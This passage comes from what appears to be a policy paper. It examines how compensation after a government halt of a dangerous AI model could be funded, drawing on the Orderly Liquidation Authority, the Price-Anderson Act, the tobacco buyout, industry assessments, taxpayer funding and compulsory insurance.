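Another objection is that the charges could fall due during a crisis, when the remaining companies are weak. By law, the FDIC must charge less in bad times and more in good times. But delaying the charges also delays repayment of the taxpayers' loan. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the OLA would add $16.2 billion to the federal deficit from 2017 to 2026, averaged over many possible outcomes, most of which involved no failure. It expected net spending of $21.3 billion but only $5.1 billion in fees by 2026, with later fees eventually covering the rest.

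The Treasury Department's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018) recommended keeping the authority for emergencies but protecting taxpayers better. The FDIC would take high-quality collateral for its loans, charge interest well above normal rates and, where possible, guarantee private loans instead of lending directly. The government would also impose any industry charge as soon as reasonably possible, well before the five-year deadline. Collateral would protect taxpayers in most financial failures, but a halted AI developer might have little collateral to offer.

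Taxpayers could lose money even if the industry repaid every loan because, as a former president of the Dallas Federal Reserve Bank pointed out, companies could deduct the charges from their taxable profits. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting $86 billion could reduce tax revenue by about $18 billion. To protect taxpayers completely, a halt statute would have to make the charges nondeductible.

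### Reactor owners and nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners share the cost of compensating the public after a nuclear accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most insurers offer. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Together the two layers provide about $16.3 billion.

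No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The yearly limit protects the owners from ruin but may make victims wait. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage above the total, and the act contains no rule on where the money would come from.

The second layer has never been used. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced the most claims, which cost about $71 million. But a disaster could easily exceed the limit. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call this limit a subsidy because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

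AI developers could not divide a bill among as many companies. An $86 billion bill shared equally would come to about $900 million each for 95 companies, but $17.2 billion each for five.

The Price-Anderson Act compensates the neighbors of a damaged reactor, while a halt guarantee would compensate the people who financed a model that officials thought was dangerous. Making careful companies compensate injured neighbors is much easier to justify than making them compensate a rival's shareholders. The act is therefore a better precedent for a fund that pays the victims of an AI accident than for a halt guarantee.

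Under the Price-Anderson Act, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors can count as one reactor, which cuts its maximum charge from $995.6 million to $165.9 million. If Congress charged AI developers per model, they would have a strong reason to describe several models as one.

### Cigarette makers and tobacco growers

The 2004 tobacco buyout is closer to a halt guarantee, because an industry paid for losses that a change in government policy had caused. Since the 1930s the government had supported tobacco prices and used quotas to limit how much growers could sell. Congress ended the system after the 2004 crop, which made the quotas worthless, and compensated quota owners and growers with money from tobacco manufacturers and importers.

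The Congressional Research Service (2005) put the compensation at about $9.6 billion. The government paid it in ten equal yearly installments, according to the Federal Register (2005). The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Support for Tobacco and the 2026 Farm Bill* (2026) notes that Congress capped total spending from the fees at $10.14 billion and let recipients keep growing tobacco.

The government first divided the yearly bill among types of product. The Code of Federal Regulations assigned 2.8% to cigars and less than 0.1% to pipe tobacco, while cigarettes accounted for about 96%. Each company then paid a share of its product's total. If the charges did not raise enough, the U.S. Code required the government to collect more from the same industry.

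The tobacco assessment was easier to run than an AI assessment would be. Congress knew the approximate cost in advance and could spread it over ten years. Manufacturers also got something in return, because they could expect cheaper tobacco once price supports ended. After an AI halt, the cost would arise suddenly, and its size might depend on a long dispute over the value of a banned model.

The rule for shortfalls would also be risky in a small industry. If five developers owed equal shares and one stopped paying, each of the other four would owe 25% more. That increase could leave another developer unable to pay, which would raise the charge again for the remaining three.

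### The size of the charge on AI companies

Suppose the AI companies that have to pay have combined revenue of $200 billion a year, and the government spreads the bill over five years. The table shows the charge before interest, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Guarantee | Top-up bill | Yearly charge | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors only, business lawful | 45 | 9 | 4.5% |
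| Creditors and shareholders, business lawful | 86 | 17.2 | 8.6% |
| Creditors and shareholders, market value | 445 | 89 | 44.5% |

If the Treasury lent $86 billion at 5% and the companies repaid the principal in five equal installments, they would also owe $12.9 billion in interest. This would raise the average charge to 9.9% of revenue.

Revenue also overstates what the companies can afford, because developers spend so much on computing power. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's article on its short-term computing purchases. Companies that can still raise money from investors could probably bear a charge of 4.5%, though it would be painful, but a charge of 44.5% would bankrupt most of them.

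Congress could limit the yearly charge, as it did for reactor owners. At a limit of 5% of revenue, the companies would take almost nine years to repay $86 billion and more than 44 years to repay $445 billion, even without interest, so an industry assessment cannot realistically support a promise to pay shareholders market value.

### Several halts at once

Officials might halt several developers at once, for example because the developers all used the same dangerous training method. Suppose a second halted developer leaves another $86 billion bill and had earned $60 billion of the payers' $200 billion in revenue. The remaining companies would then have to pay $34.4 billion a year, almost 25% of their $140 billion in revenue. If officials halted every frontier developer, hardly any companies would be left to pay.

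The financial system has a similar weakness, though it has many more large companies. The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that the FDIC had no documented plan for several large financial companies failing at once. A halt statute should specify in advance who pays after an industry-wide order. The realistic choices are taxpayers and the larger technology companies that would still have other lines of business.

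### Rivals that gain from a halt

If officials halt only one developer, its customers will probably move to its rivals. Suppose the halted developer had $60 billion in annual revenue, and rivals pick up $40 billion of it and keep 30% of that as profit. They would gain $12 billion a year, enough to cover the $9 billion charge for creditors but not a charge of $17.2 billion.

Congress could charge each company according to how much it gained from the halt, which seems fairer than charging all of them equally. But AI companies are growing quickly anyway, so it would be hard to prove which new customers came because of the halt. It would be simpler to charge each company according to its market share a year after the order, since the companies that gained most would have larger shares by then.

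The charge would also discourage a company from exaggerating the dangers of a rival's model to the government in the hope of profiting from a halt. But it might discourage honest warnings too. Amazon's researchers reported the flaw that led to the June 2026 suspension. If Amazon had expected to pay part of the resulting compensation, it would have had a reason not to report the flaw. A statute could therefore reduce the charge for a company that reported a real danger in good faith.

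### Charging by revenue, computing power or risk

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, since companies already report it to investors or tax authorities. But a company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest of its business, and it could manipulate that split. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a developer could be training a very risky model while earning almost nothing.

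Computing power is closer to the source of the risk, because the most capable models generally need the most of it. But Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that the amount of computation used in training measures a model's scale, not its capability. A charge on computing power would also apply to a company that used its chips to run harmless older models, unless the charge covered only training.

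Charging by assessed risk would give developers the best incentives, if anyone could assess the risk reliably. The assessor might look at safety tests, security against theft and past incidents. Developers would dispute ratings that cost them money, and they might become less willing to share bad test results.

The choice could greatly change who pays. Suppose three companies share the yearly charge of $17.2 billion. Company C is the smallest, but an assessor considers it three times as risky per dollar of revenue as the other two.

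| Company | Revenue ($bn) | Share of computing power | Charge by revenue ($bn) | Charge by computing power ($bn) | Charge by revenue and risk ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 50% | 10.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| B | 60 | 30% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| C | 20 | 20% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The risk-based charge takes more than a fifth of Company C's revenue. This might encourage it to become safer, but could also force it out of business and leave the market to A and B. A sensible compromise would be to charge mainly by revenue and add a limited surcharge for clear failures, such as hiding test results or breaking published safety rules. An assessor can prove those more easily than a general level of risk.

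### Paying before or after a halt

The Orderly Liquidation Authority charges companies only after a failure, so the failed company escapes the charge. Collecting money in advance would make every developer contribute, including the one that officials later halt. If riskier developers paid more, advance charges would also reduce the moral hazard of a free guarantee.

But building a fund would be slow. A charge of 2% of revenue would raise $4 billion a year from companies with $200 billion of revenue. At that rate, it would take more than 11 years to collect $45 billion and more than 21 years to collect $86 billion. The industry would probably change completely in that time. A large fund might also tempt officials to order a halt too readily, because the compensation money would already be there.

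Price-Anderson combines the two methods. Reactor owners pay for insurance every year and pay the larger shared charge only after an accident. An AI scheme could similarly collect a small fund in advance for urgent claims, such as wages and customer refunds, and collect the rest after a halt. The fund would need only a few billion dollars, since the invented developer owed its customers $4 billion and its staff $1 billion.

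### Cloud and chip companies

Including cloud and chip companies would spread the cost much more widely. The five largest cloud and technology companies alone were likely to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. A 1% charge on that investment would raise $8 billion a year, or $40 billion over five years, which would almost cover the creditors' $45 billion. These companies would still have other business if officials halted every frontier developer, although their investment would fall sharply.

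Cloud companies profit from the AI boom, so there is a reasonable case for charging them. But they would also be among the guarantee's main beneficiaries. In the worked case, half of the $45 billion goes to one cloud provider. If all cloud companies paid the charge, those that had avoided a risky contract would be compensating a competitor that had signed one. Congress could exclude cloud providers from the scheme, so that they neither paid nor claimed. That would cut the cost of compensating creditors to $22.5 billion, but smaller providers might then fail after a halt.

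Thomas proposes a charge on computing providers for a different purpose, to fund an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that regulates brokers under government supervision. Providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, including those that run foreign models on American computers. No single developer would then have much financial influence over the watchdog. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge.

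The idea had powerful supporters by July 2026. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, although it was unclear who would fund it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted the industry to pay.

These proposals would pay for oversight, not for the much larger losses after a halt. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. At that rate, 500 engineers would cost $500 million a year, compared with the $17.2 billion a year needed for the $86 billion bill. The watchdog could still make a later assessment easier, because it would already have a list of companies and a way to collect money from them.

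### Payment by taxpayers

If Congress creates no assessment, successful claimants will normally collect from the Judgment Fund, the Treasury's permanent fund for court judgments. It has no fixed size, so it could pay a very large award, but claimants would first have to win in court or reach a settlement. A supplier that needed its money within weeks might fail before then.

The best argument for using public money is that a halt protects everyone. In Armstrong, the case about the unfinished boats, the Supreme Court said the Fifth Amendment is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear costs that the public should share. Rival developers could object to an industry assessment on the same ground, especially if their own models were safe.

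Taxpayers could also absorb the cost more easily. Spread across about 130 million American households, $86 billion is roughly $660 each, and $445 billion is about $3,400. But many of those households own no AI stock and would be compensating people much richer than they are. Using public money to compensate creditors, staff and customers is easier to defend than using it to compensate shareholders, who would have kept the profits if the model had succeeded.

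Neither method gives the officials who order a halt a financial reason to limit its cost. Industry pays an assessment, and the agency responsible for a judgment usually does not have to repay the Judgment Fund. Congress could require the agency to report the expected cost of compensation when it issues an order, without taking the money from its budget. Officials would then have to consider the cost but could still act quickly against a serious danger.

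A promise like the one in section 5394 could not rule out public payment. If a court found that a halt was a taking, the United States would owe just compensation whether or not the industry could cover it. Congress could try to recover the money from AI companies afterward, but taxpayers would bear whatever the companies could not pay.

### Compulsory insurance

Congress could instead require each developer to insure its creditors against a halt. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of a halt that would leave creditors $45 billion short, a fair premium would be $900 million a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. A developer with a 4% chance of the same shortfall would pay twice as much, so each company would pay for its own risk instead of its rivals'. Because insurance would be compulsory, the safest developers couldn't opt out and leave insurers with only the riskiest ones.

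The main difficulty is finding insurers with enough money. The $500 million of insurance available for a nuclear site is only about 1% of the creditors' $45 billion, even though nuclear insurers have decades of experience to help them set premiums.

A law that required more insurance than insurers would sell could stop a developer as effectively as a halt order, but without a government decision that the developer could challenge. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this by requiring large reactors to buy only as much insurance as the market offers. An AI statute could do the same and cover losses above that amount with assessments or public money.
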